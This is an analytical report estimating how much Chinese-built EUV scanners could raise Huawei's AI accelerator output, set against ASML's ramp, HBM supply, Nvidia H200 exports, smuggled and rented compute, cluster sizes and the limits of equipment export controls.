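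ASML's early years are a better model for a new Chinese scanner. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports about 1 million wafers from 2013 to 2017 and another 900,000 in 2018. The number of production scanners rose from about 9 to 27 during 2018, so each averaged perhaps 50,000 exposures that year. The slides give a higher total of 4 million wafers up to 2018, so the true average may have been about 100,000.

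| Scanner | Exposures per month | EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXE:3600D at rated speed, 85% uptime | 98,000 | 20 | 4,900 |
| ASML scanner, Patel's assumptions | 49,000 | 20 | 2,400 |
| Average ASML scanner, 2022 | 29,000 | 20 | 1,400 |
| Weak first-generation scanner | 22,000 | 15 | 1,400 |
| Average ASML scanner, 2018 | 4,000 | 15 | 280 |

The "weak" scanner still makes three-quarters as many exposures as the average ASML machine did in 2022, and about five times as many as the average in 2018. The 2018 figure is a pessimistic guide for China, though, because many of those machines were newly installed or still being used for development. A Chinese fab short of advanced chips would have more reason to keep every scanner busy.

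### From wafers to accelerators

The table below is based on a package like the Ascend 950's, with two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer holds about 140 such dies. For ASML's scanners, the assumed yield is 76 percent, based on TSMC's 2023 defect density. For the weak scanner, it is 35 percent, the yield that Epoch AI's example implies for SMIC.

The Ascend 950 delivers 0.5 H100e on SMIC's N+3 process, at a transistor density of 113 MTr/mm². If computing power rises in proportion to density, the same area of silicon would deliver about 0.6 H100e on a 5 nm-class process and 1.0 on a 3 nm-class one.

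| Per scanner | ASML, rated speed | ASML, Patel's assumptions | Weak first-generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 3 nm-class | 3 nm-class | 5 nm-class |
| Wafers per month | 4,900 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| Dies per wafer | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Yield | 76% | 76% | 35% |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accelerators per year | 3.1 million | 1.6 million | 420,000 |
| H100e per accelerator | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
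| H100e per year | 3.1 million | 1.6 million | 250,000 |

One weak scanner could therefore print the logic for more than 240,000 accelerators, the number Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could equip in 2026. Thirty such scanners could print the logic for nearly 13 million accelerators, or 7.6 million H100e, almost nine times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Even at ASML's 2018 rate of exposures, thirty scanners would support about 1.5 million H100e.

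China should have much more memory by the time Chinese scanners are likely to be in volume use. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, it has enough HBM for 12 to 18 million H100e. Making enough logic dies to match would take about 50 to 70 weak scanners.

The rest of the fab would need enough capacity to match the EUV scanners. Thirty weak scanners would support 43,000 wafers a month, about as many as Patel and colleagues estimated for all of SMIC's advanced lines at the end of 2025. Each wafer would also need dozens of DUV exposures, which is one reason China's plan to build its own immersion scanners would still matter after EUV arrived.

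### A check against scanners per gigawatt

Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built around Nvidia's Rubin requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Making them takes about 2 million EUV exposures. At 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, a scanner makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so a gigawatt requires about three and a half scanners running for a year.

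His figures also provide a check on the conversion from wafers to accelerators. If a Rubin has two full-size logic dies, as its predecessor does, a 3 nm wafer fits about thirty Rubins. At TSMC's 2023 defect density, 57 percent of the dies would work, and 55,000 wafers would yield about 940,000 Rubins. One gigawatt would then supply only about 1 kilowatt per Rubin, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. A Rubin needs considerably more, so the real number of chips per gigawatt must be much lower.

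Patel gets at most half as many accelerators from a wafer as this method does, perhaps because he assumed lower yields or counted the processors and network chips that surround the accelerators. Applying the same discount to the Chinese case would cut the output of thirty weak scanners to at most 3.8 million H100e, still more than four times Huawei's 2026 output.

Patel's cost figures help explain why a poor scanner could still be worth running. Three and a half ASML scanners cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data-centre capacity they supply costs about $50 billion. If a Chinese scanner cost the same but printed a quarter as many wafers, the scanners for that gigawatt would cost about $5 billion, roughly a tenth of the total. Chinese AI companies cannot buy better chips freely, so they might accept a machine that TSMC would reject.

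### The inputs that matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling a scanner's uptime has the same effect as adding a second scanner. The number of scanners matters less in practice because the other inputs are so uncertain. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the weak-scanner case.

| Change | H100e per scanner per year |
|---|---|
| None | 250,000 |
| Uptime of 80% instead of 50% | 410,000 |
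| Half as many defects (yield of 59%) | 430,000 |
| Design as efficient as Nvidia's H100 | 420,000 |
| EUV on 5 layers instead of 15 | 760,000 |
| One 800 mm² die instead of two of 400 mm² (yield of 12%) | 75,000 |
| Exposures at ASML's 2018 rate | 49,000 |

The highest figure is more than fifteen times the lowest. By comparison, going from thirty scanners to sixty only doubles the total.

In the five-layer case, SMIC would use EUV only on the layers that now need quadruple patterning, and each scanner would serve three times as many wafers. SMIC would still need multipatterning on the other fine layers to reach the same density, so it would give up part of the gain in yield and production time. That could still be worthwhile if SMIC had few scanners. With more scanners, it could move more layers to EUV.

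A small fleet is also more vulnerable to breakdowns, which the formula leaves out. If a fab has three scanners and one fails, it loses a third of its EUV capacity until engineers repair it, and half-finished wafers pile up in front of the other two. The scanners must also match, because a layer printed on one has to line up with a layer printed on another. ASML's specification for the NXE:3600D allows an error of only 1.1 nm between machines. Early Chinese scanners, largely built by hand, may differ by more than that. The fab would then have to send each wafer back to the same machine for its critical layers, leaving some scanners idle while wafers queued for others.

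### ASML's ramp as a guide

ASML took longer to build thirty scanners than its current output suggests. It shipped its second generation of EUV machines in 2013 and its third in 2015, and customers began ordering the production-ready NXE:3400 in batches in 2016. According to AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production*, it still missed its targets, shipping 18 scanners in 2018 against a target of 20, and 26 in 2019 against a target of 30.

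The table below combines these figures with the later shipments that Maas and colleagues give. The last two columns show the logic output a Chinese fleet of the same size could support at the weak scanner's exposure rate and at ASML's 2018 rate, assuming the same yield and chip design in both cases.

| Year | Shipped | Total at year's end | Million H100e per year, weak-scanner rate | Million H100e per year, ASML's 2018 rate |
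|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 | 9 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 2018 | 18 | 27 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 2019 | 26 | 53 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 32 | 85 | 22 | 4.2 |
| 2021 | 42 | 127 | 32 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 54 | 181 | 46 | 8.9 |

A Chinese manufacturer that repeated this ramp would pass thirty scanners during its third year and fifty by the end of that year. Actual output would probably start near the last column and move towards the second-to-last as engineers made the machines more reliable. According to Maas and colleagues' wafer counts, the average ASML scanner made several times as many exposures in 2022 as in 2018, so this improvement can happen quickly.

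ASML's EUV shipments have grown unevenly since 2022, with 44 scanners shipped in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026). ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard scanners. It plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and is studying another 30 percent for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 110 a year. Patel had expected ASML to pass 100 a year only around 2030. In the spring of 2026, he estimated that 250 to 300 scanners were already in use, and he expects about 700 by the end of the decade.

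Newer scanners are also faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), a model expected in early 2027 would print 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. Running without a break, each machine would make 21,600 more exposures a month, which equals the weak Chinese scanner's entire monthly output.

Matching ASML's fleet would therefore be far harder than supplying Huawei. At Patel's rate, 300 ASML scanners make as many exposures as about 675 weak scanners, and the 65 that ASML can build in 2026 make as many as about 145 weak ones. The AI Futures Project puts possible Chinese demand at more than 100 scanners a year, whereas ASML's customers at first wanted tens a year. ASML could not meet even that lower demand in 2018 and 2019, and it will have taken more than a decade from its first production scanners to reach 100 a year.

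China would hardly need 100 new scanners a year for accelerators alone. One year's 100 scanners, running at the weak scanner's rate, would support about 25 million H100e a year, more than Nvidia's estimated output in 2026. Chinese phone and computer processors would use some of the scanners, but the largest additional demand would come from memory.

### Sharing scanners with memory makers

The leading DRAM makers already use EUV on several layers of their newest chips and are moving more layers from multipatterning to single EUV exposures. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 34 percent in 2025. Those shares cover every type of machine, so they only roughly indicate who gets the EUV scanners.

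Patel's figures allow a closer estimate. Of the 2 million exposures behind a gigawatt of Rubins, 3 nm logic takes 1.1 million. The 6,000 wafers at 5 nm take perhaps 90,000, assuming 15 each. That leaves about 800,000 for 170,000 DRAM wafers, or roughly five each. Memory accounts for about 40 percent of the EUV exposures for a modern AI system, because the system needs about three DRAM wafers for each logic wafer.

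At five exposures per wafer, a weak Chinese scanner could serve about 4,300 DRAM wafers a month. The table divides thirty scanners between the two uses.

| Scanners for logic | Scanners for memory | Logic output (million H100e per year) | DRAM wafers per month using EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.1 | 43,000 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.8 | 65,000 |
| 7 | 23 | 1.8 | 99,000 |

The capacity in the last row would nearly cover the 100,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote to HBM at the end of 2028. Seven scanners would still print more logic than Chinese HBM could support that year, which Epoch AI puts at about 1 million H100e. On these numbers, China could use most of a small fleet for memory without leaving Huawei short of logic dies.

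Ordinary memory would need far more scanners. If China processed 2 million DRAM wafers a month, as in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, using EUV on all of them would occupy more than 460 weak scanners. The 30 percent of wafers used for HBM would occupy about 140 of those. Memory production on that scale would help explain demand for more than 100 machines a year.

Memory makers have less use for a poor EUV scanner, however. CXMT already makes DRAM without EUV, and because DRAM is a commodity, its makers try to keep the cost of each exposure low. In its 2025 annual report, ASML attributes the wider use of EUV in DRAM to a falling cost per exposure as its scanners became more mature and productive. A slow machine that breaks down half the time would save CXMT little money compared with the immersion scanners it already has.

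Logic makers, with their large dies, would gain more from each early machine than memory makers would. Outside China, customers compete for scanners by placing orders years ahead, and even the largest may not get as many as they want. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC will get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV scanners in 2027, though it wants about 45 (LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). In China, the government is likely to decide who gets scanners, and would probably send the first machines to SMIC or to a fab linked to Huawei. Memory makers would become serious competitors for scanners once China had several dozen reliable enough to lower the cost of DRAM.

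## How much would EUV narrow the gap in training compute?

A few weak Chinese EUV scanners would barely change the gap in national computing power. Several dozen, running by the early 2030s, could raise Huawei's output by as much as two-thirds if China also had enough memory to match. World output of AI computing power currently grows that much in about seven months. The effect on training is harder to judge, because a country can train a leading model with a small part of its chips if it puts them in one place.

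### Output, stock and frontier training capacity

A country's yearly chip output is the total computing power of the chips its companies make in a year. Its national stock is all the AI compute installed there, including imported and older chips. Its frontier training capacity is the compute its developers can combine to train leading-edge models.

China appears to trail the United States by less in accumulated AI compute than in chip production. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and the compute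 they rent abroad.

Neither share shows how much compute a Chinese developer can use for one training run. Companies need many of their chips to serve users, and rival firms divide up the rest. Different types of chips are also hard to combine in one cluster. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American lab does, which is difficult when they compete so hard with one another. A Chinese developer can also train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, which appear in neither China's output nor its stock.

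### Where China's compute comes from

| Source | H100e | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies | 1.1–1.5 million | Made in 2026 |
| Licensed Nvidia H200s | 20,000–100,000 | Reached the mainland by November 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000–1.6 million) | Total up to the end of 2025 |
| Foreign cloud | About 1 million (range 670,000–9 million) | Rented in 2026 |

The Substrate predicted that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Nvidia's B300 is about 3.4 times as fast as an H100, so the forecast comes to roughly 1.1 million H100e. About 60 percent would come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The forecast did not count rented compute.

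An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the forecast implied about 650,000 imported H200s. The US did allow large-scale sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case instead of presuming denial, and it approved about ten Chinese buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

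Beijing then held up the chips. Chinese companies need approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, for each purchase. In mid-July the US export control official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each in August. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

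Between 20,000 and 100,000 H200s therefore reached the mainland, depending on how many of the ten approved buyers got a share. That is 3 to 15 percent of what the forecast implied. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, though some may still be in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

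Chinese companies cannot run all 600,000 stranded chips in Hong Kong because its data centres lack the power capacity. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* puts the total capacity of the city's 47 data centres at about 581 megawatts and the power use of a server with eight H200s at about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, the chips would need about 750 megawatts.

The forecast of total compute held up better than its breakdown by source. It implied about 270,000 H100e from Ascends made in China, while Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 880,000. Some of the difference arises because Epoch AI's figure includes Ascends with TSMC-made dies. Still, Chinese companies' own chips probably match or exceed the forecast's total for all sources in 2026.

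Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled compute in two ways. The first adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

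The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for detection rates from 10 to 80 percent. A single case can also change the total substantially. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI counts the case as up to 141,000 H100e.

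**Foreign cloud.** Cloud providers do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article in The Substrate, puts the figure anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may stop that growth. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s and reports that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand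 and Brazil, except to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

The investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If all of that were spent on B300s at $40,000 each, it would buy 3.7 to 5.3 million H100e. The true amount would be smaller because the revenue also covers networking equipment, but the forecast suggests that Chinese demand for foreign cloud was at least as large as the Institute for Progress assumed. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

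The Institute for Progress estimates the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, or 3.6 million without foreign cloud. Other figures support the lower number. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a stock of about 2 million at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies are adding 1.1 to 1.5 million in 2026, not counting newly smuggled chips. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated 2.5 to 2.8 million, including remote access, based on both supply and demand.

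### Three scenarios to 2033

The scenarios below are original arithmetic, not published forecasts. They use Huawei to stand for Chinese production as a whole.

The scenario without EUV assumes that Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2033. That is the middle of the range in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, reached three years late because CXMT is behind schedule with HBM. Output grows by the same percentage each year from 1 million H100e in 2028, so Huawei makes about 33 million from 2029 to 2033.

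In the other two scenarios, each EUV scanner adds between 49,000 and 250,000 H100e a year. The low figure assumes the exposure rate of the weak first-generation scanner, and the high figure assumes ASML's 2018 rate. One scenario has five scanners running from 2030, and the other has ten in 2031, 25 in 2032 and 40 in 2033.

| | No EUV | Five scanners from 2030 | Forty scanners by 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
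| Extra output in 2033 (million H100e) | 0 | 0.2–1.3 | 2–10 |
| Huawei's total output in 2033 (million H100e) | 15 | 15–16 | 17–25 |
| Extra compute made by the end of 2033 (million H100e) | 0 | 1–5 | 4–19 |
| 2033 output as a share of Nvidia's in 2028 | 15% | 15–16% | 17–25% |
| Share of Nvidia's 2033 output, if Nvidia grows 25% a year after 2028 | 5% | 5% | 6–8% |

Five scanners would make almost no difference to the national total. Forty could matter, but the range of estimates is wide because so much depends on how reliably the machines run.

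The estimates of extra output are probably too high in both EUV scenarios because they treat every wafer from an EUV scanner as an addition to what SMIC would have made anyway. But SMIC would use some of the scanners on wafers that it now prints with immersion DUV, where the gain would come mostly from better yield. The extra chips would also need HBM, and its supply could still be the tighter limit.

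The dates are also optimistic, because to have even five scanners in production in 2030, China would have to move from prototype to factory more than twice as fast as ASML did. The scenario without EUV is by far the most likely through 2033.

### An upper bound

A simpler calculation gives an upper bound. If Huawei had all the memory in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, and EUV doubled the computing power of each chip without reducing the number Huawei could make, its output would rise from 12–18 million H100e to 24–36 million. That would still be about a quarter to a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

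Real output would fall well short of the ceiling for several reasons:

- **Density.** Even a move from SMIC's N+4 to a 3 nm-class process would get only about 1.6 times as much computing power from the same silicon, and SMIC's first EUV process would probably gain almost nothing.
- **Scanners.** Making that many chips would take roughly 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month at present yields. With 20 EUV layers per wafer, as at 3 nm, a weak scanner could support about 1,100 wafers a month. China would need 75 to 110 of them.
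- **Yield.** The first EUV wafers would probably have more defects than those from the DUV process they replaced.
- **Memory bandwidth.** Tasks limited by memory, such as writing out a long answer, would speed up much less than the arithmetic.

Timing would reduce the effect further. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled roughly every nine months. If that continued, a one-time doubling of Huawei's output would offset about nine months of growth elsewhere. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier.

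Growth that fast is unlikely to last until 2033. But even at 25 percent a year, Nvidia would make three times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2028. Huawei would have to triple its output to keep the same share.

### Selling H200s instead

Export policy could change China's supply of compute faster than a scanner could. In December 2025, using his high estimate of Huawei's production, McGuire calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On Epoch AI's lower projection for Chinese HBM, three million H200s would be about three times Huawei's total output in 2028.

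Three million H200s equal the yearly output of about twelve weak EUV scanners, or about sixty running at ASML's 2018 rate. Nvidia could have delivered the chips within about a year, but China is unlikely to have that many scanners before the late 2030s.

The sale that McGuire described did not happen, and the conditions attached to the January rule would probably have prevented it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 for customers worldwide, so half of the American share would be less than three million even if the rule counted every type of chip. But the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong alone amount to more than two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output, and Beijing could let them in at any time if Washington did not object.

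Nvidia's chips become outdated and Washington can stop further shipments, whereas a domestic scanner would keep making chips for years without depending on a foreign licence. This may explain why China turned away chips that its own companies wanted. McGuire thought such refusals were almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but Beijing was still restricting H200 imports almost a year after Washington had agreed to the sales.

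### The largest clusters

The largest known data centres in the two countries differ much more in capacity than the national stocks do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, therefore has nearly 1.2 million H100e.

| Data centre | Country | H100e | Date |
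|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | About 1.2 million | November 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | August 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 141,000 | Early 2028 (projected) |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 151,000 | December 2027 (projected) |

Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size from satellite images. It measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and converted that into electrical power and then into chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI also compared its power estimate with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

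China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage at Horinger is of chips. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of energy as Huawei's. EUV would improve efficiency as well as density, but the efficiency gain would be worth less in China than to an American company waiting for a grid connection.

Chinese developers may have access to much larger clusters abroad. SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is the largest customer of Oracle, an American cloud provider. Their biggest joint cluster, in South-East Asia, was due to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents, or about 850,000 H100e, in the summer of 2026. That would be ten times as large as Horinger and nearly equal to Huawei's output for the year. The new US rule targets this kind of arrangement.

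### How much compute a leading model needs

The Substrate estimated that 320,000 B300-equivalents could simultaneously train about six models on the scale of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Each run would therefore use about 180,000 H100e, more than twice what Horinger has.

McGuire says that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that pace, a leading run in December 2026 would use between seven and eight times as much compute as Grok 4. Finishing it in the same time as Grok 4 would take about 1.4 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 has. A developer could train for longer on fewer chips, but at Horinger the run would take 17 times as long.

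China has enough total compute for a run of that size. Excluding foreign cloud, its stock is about 3.6 million H100e, so a Grok 4-scale run would take 5 percent of it and a run at today's frontier nearly 40 percent. The United States probably has around 40 million H100e, and the same frontier run would take 3 or 4 percent of that. China could support one or two such runs if the government forced companies to pool their chips, while American developers can carry out several at once on their own.

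Chinese developers need that scale less than these figures imply. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. By the institute's reasoning in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese labs recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

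Those numbers allow a rough estimate of how much EUV would shorten the lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if the lead shrinks evenly with each doubling of Chinese compute, each doubling shortens it by about three months. An EUV programme that reached the upper bound would move Chinese models about three months closer to the frontier, or less if distillation already makes up part of the difference. The actual relationship may be less regular.

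### Concentrating the chips

A small fleet of scanners could still matter for training if all its chips went to one developer. Five weak scanners would make up to 1.25 million H100e a year, enough to fill a data centre the size of Colossus 2. In 2026, a cluster of that size could train a frontier model.

If leading training runs grow only as fast as Nvidia's output, which would be about 13 times higher in 2033 than in 2026 under the assumptions above, a leading run in 2033 would use about 19 million H100e. Without EUV, that would be 55 percent of all the compute Huawei had made since 2029. With five scanners the share would be 48 to 54 percent, and with several dozen it would be 36 to 50 percent. EUV would make it easier for China to supply the chips for a frontier run, but Beijing would still have to commit a third or more of Huawei's output since 2029 to a single project.

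Putting chips in one building is also not enough, as DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends showed. In a sign of progress, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If those were Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would have had about 40,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what a Grok 4-scale run needs.

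Most leading Chinese models probably still depend on Nvidia chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

### Where the shortage matters most

An AI developer needs compute for more than the final training run. It runs many smaller experiments beforehand to decide what to build, and afterwards it needs chips to serve the model to users. It can protect one large run by taking chips from these other uses, but it then tests fewer ideas and serves fewer customers.

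The shortage is severe. DeepSeek said in a December 2025 technical paper that compute was its biggest constraint. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) cites a leaked transcript indicating that the company wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000.

As an AI product becomes popular, it takes more compute to serve its users, and the money it earns pays for more chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Chinese firms partly avoid the cost of serving users by publishing their models' weights, which lets companies abroad run the models on their own chips.

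The shortage also limits what China can sell abroad. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. A Chinese company that wanted to build one would have to take the chips from customers at home.

Ascends made with EUV would probably ease these shortages first. Chinese labs increasingly use domestic chips to run their models and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Tom's Hardware. Inference is easier than training to spread across many separate machines, so a lab can use Ascends for it without connecting tens of thousands of them. Any Nvidia chip that Ascends replaced in inference would become available for training. More Chinese chips could therefore help frontier training even if no developer trained a leading model on them.

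## What could equipment controls still restrict afterwards?

Once a Chinese EUV scanner was printing saleable wafers, equipment controls could no longer permanently keep China out of 3 nm-class chipmaking. They could still reduce its output and make its chips more expensive, because an EUV line also needs resist, mask blanks and machines that come almost entirely from Japan. The controls would weaken over time because Chinese toolmakers win more of their home market each year, and the scanner will probably be among the last foreign machines they replace.

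### Denial and cost

An equipment control can deny a country a capability, or it can make that capability more expensive to use and limit its scale. The US rules of October 2022 aimed at denial. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes the goal as stopping China from making any advanced chips, which for logic meant 14 or 16 nm and below. By that standard, denial had already failed, since SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. For chips of that class, the controls now raise costs and limit scale by keeping SMIC's yields low and its production slow. The EUV ban still amounts to denial only for much denser chips.

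*Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, argues that the right test of the controls is whether China can mass-produce chips efficiently. It accepts that China could make chips with only its own equipment, though very inefficiently. A slow, unreliable first scanner would change little by this test.

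But higher costs do little to stop a buyer willing to pay them, and even inefficient scanners would be a small part of the cost of the data centres they supplied. Limiting the number of chips matters more, because money alone can't quickly fix a shortage of working machines or materials.

### How much equipment China makes itself

Estimates of the domestic share of China's chip equipment purchases differ widely. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) draws on the Chinese industry association and press reports. *China Semicap* (2026), by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues at Bernstein, gives much lower figures.

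| Equipment | Domestic share in 2025, TrendForce | Domestic share in 2025, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 35% | 21% |
| Etch | Over 40% | 31% |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 27% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | Low single digits |
| Resist coaters and developers | Not given | Low single digits |

A third estimate, in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* by the market research firm Yole Group, puts the overall share at 23.2 percent, close to Bernstein's figure. All three estimates show the share rising, and Yole Group expects it to grow from 8 percent in 2021 to 39 percent in 2030.

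The 18 percent for lithography is especially misleading. Most of it consists of tools for older chips and for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce reports that state-backed bodies placed 421 orders for domestic lithography tools and components in 2025, worth 850 million yuan (about $124 million) in total, or under $300,000 per order on average. The whole sum would buy about two of ASML's immersion scanners at the prices implied by the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

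These averages don't show whether a fab could run an advanced line without imports, because one missing machine can stop the line. Most of the domestic successes TrendForce lists are on older processes. For example, Naura, China's largest toolmaker, supplies more than 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. No published figure gives the domestic share on SMIC's most advanced lines.

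Lam Research's sales in China suggest that it is lower. The American etch specialist's revenue there rose 36 percent in 2025, while sales by Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron fell. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to new advanced logic capacity, for which Chinese chipmakers buy more from Lam, and note that most of its etch tools are not banned. Chinese suppliers are strongest in etch, yet fabs expanding at the leading edge still chose American machines when they could get them.

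### Which gaps could halt an EUV line?

The effect of a cut-off depends on whether and how quickly the fab uses the item up. A fab that loses its supply of a chemical may stop within months. A fab that loses access to a type of machine can keep running the ones it has but will struggle to add more.

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Likely effect of a cut-off on a running EUV line |
|---|---|---|
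| EUV resist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu | Could halt it within months |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya | Existing chips continue, new designs stop |
| Resist coaters and developers | Tokyo Electron | No new lines |
| EUV mask inspection | Lasertec | Lower yields, riskier new masks |
| Scanner optics and lasers | Zeiss, Trumpf, Cymer | Fewer new scanners and spare parts, if the maker still imports them |
| Servicing of immersion scanners | ASML | Gradual loss of capacity on the other layers |
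| Etch and deposition tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Slower expansion, lower yields |
| Design software | American companies | Slower work on new chips |

Resist is the clearest case of an input whose loss could halt production. Estimates of Japan's share of the EUV resist market range from nearly 85 percent (Tom's Hardware, *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*) to 95 percent (TrendForce, *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency*, 2025). High-end resists last only three to six months, so a fab can't stockpile much.

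In a small precedent from 2021, Shin-Etsu halted resist deliveries to China, citing production limits, according to an account quoted in Asia Times. SMIC's efficiency fell by 20 percent, and the memory maker YMTC delayed deliveries to its customers. Those chipmakers used older resists that other suppliers also made, whereas an EUV line would have fewer alternative suppliers.

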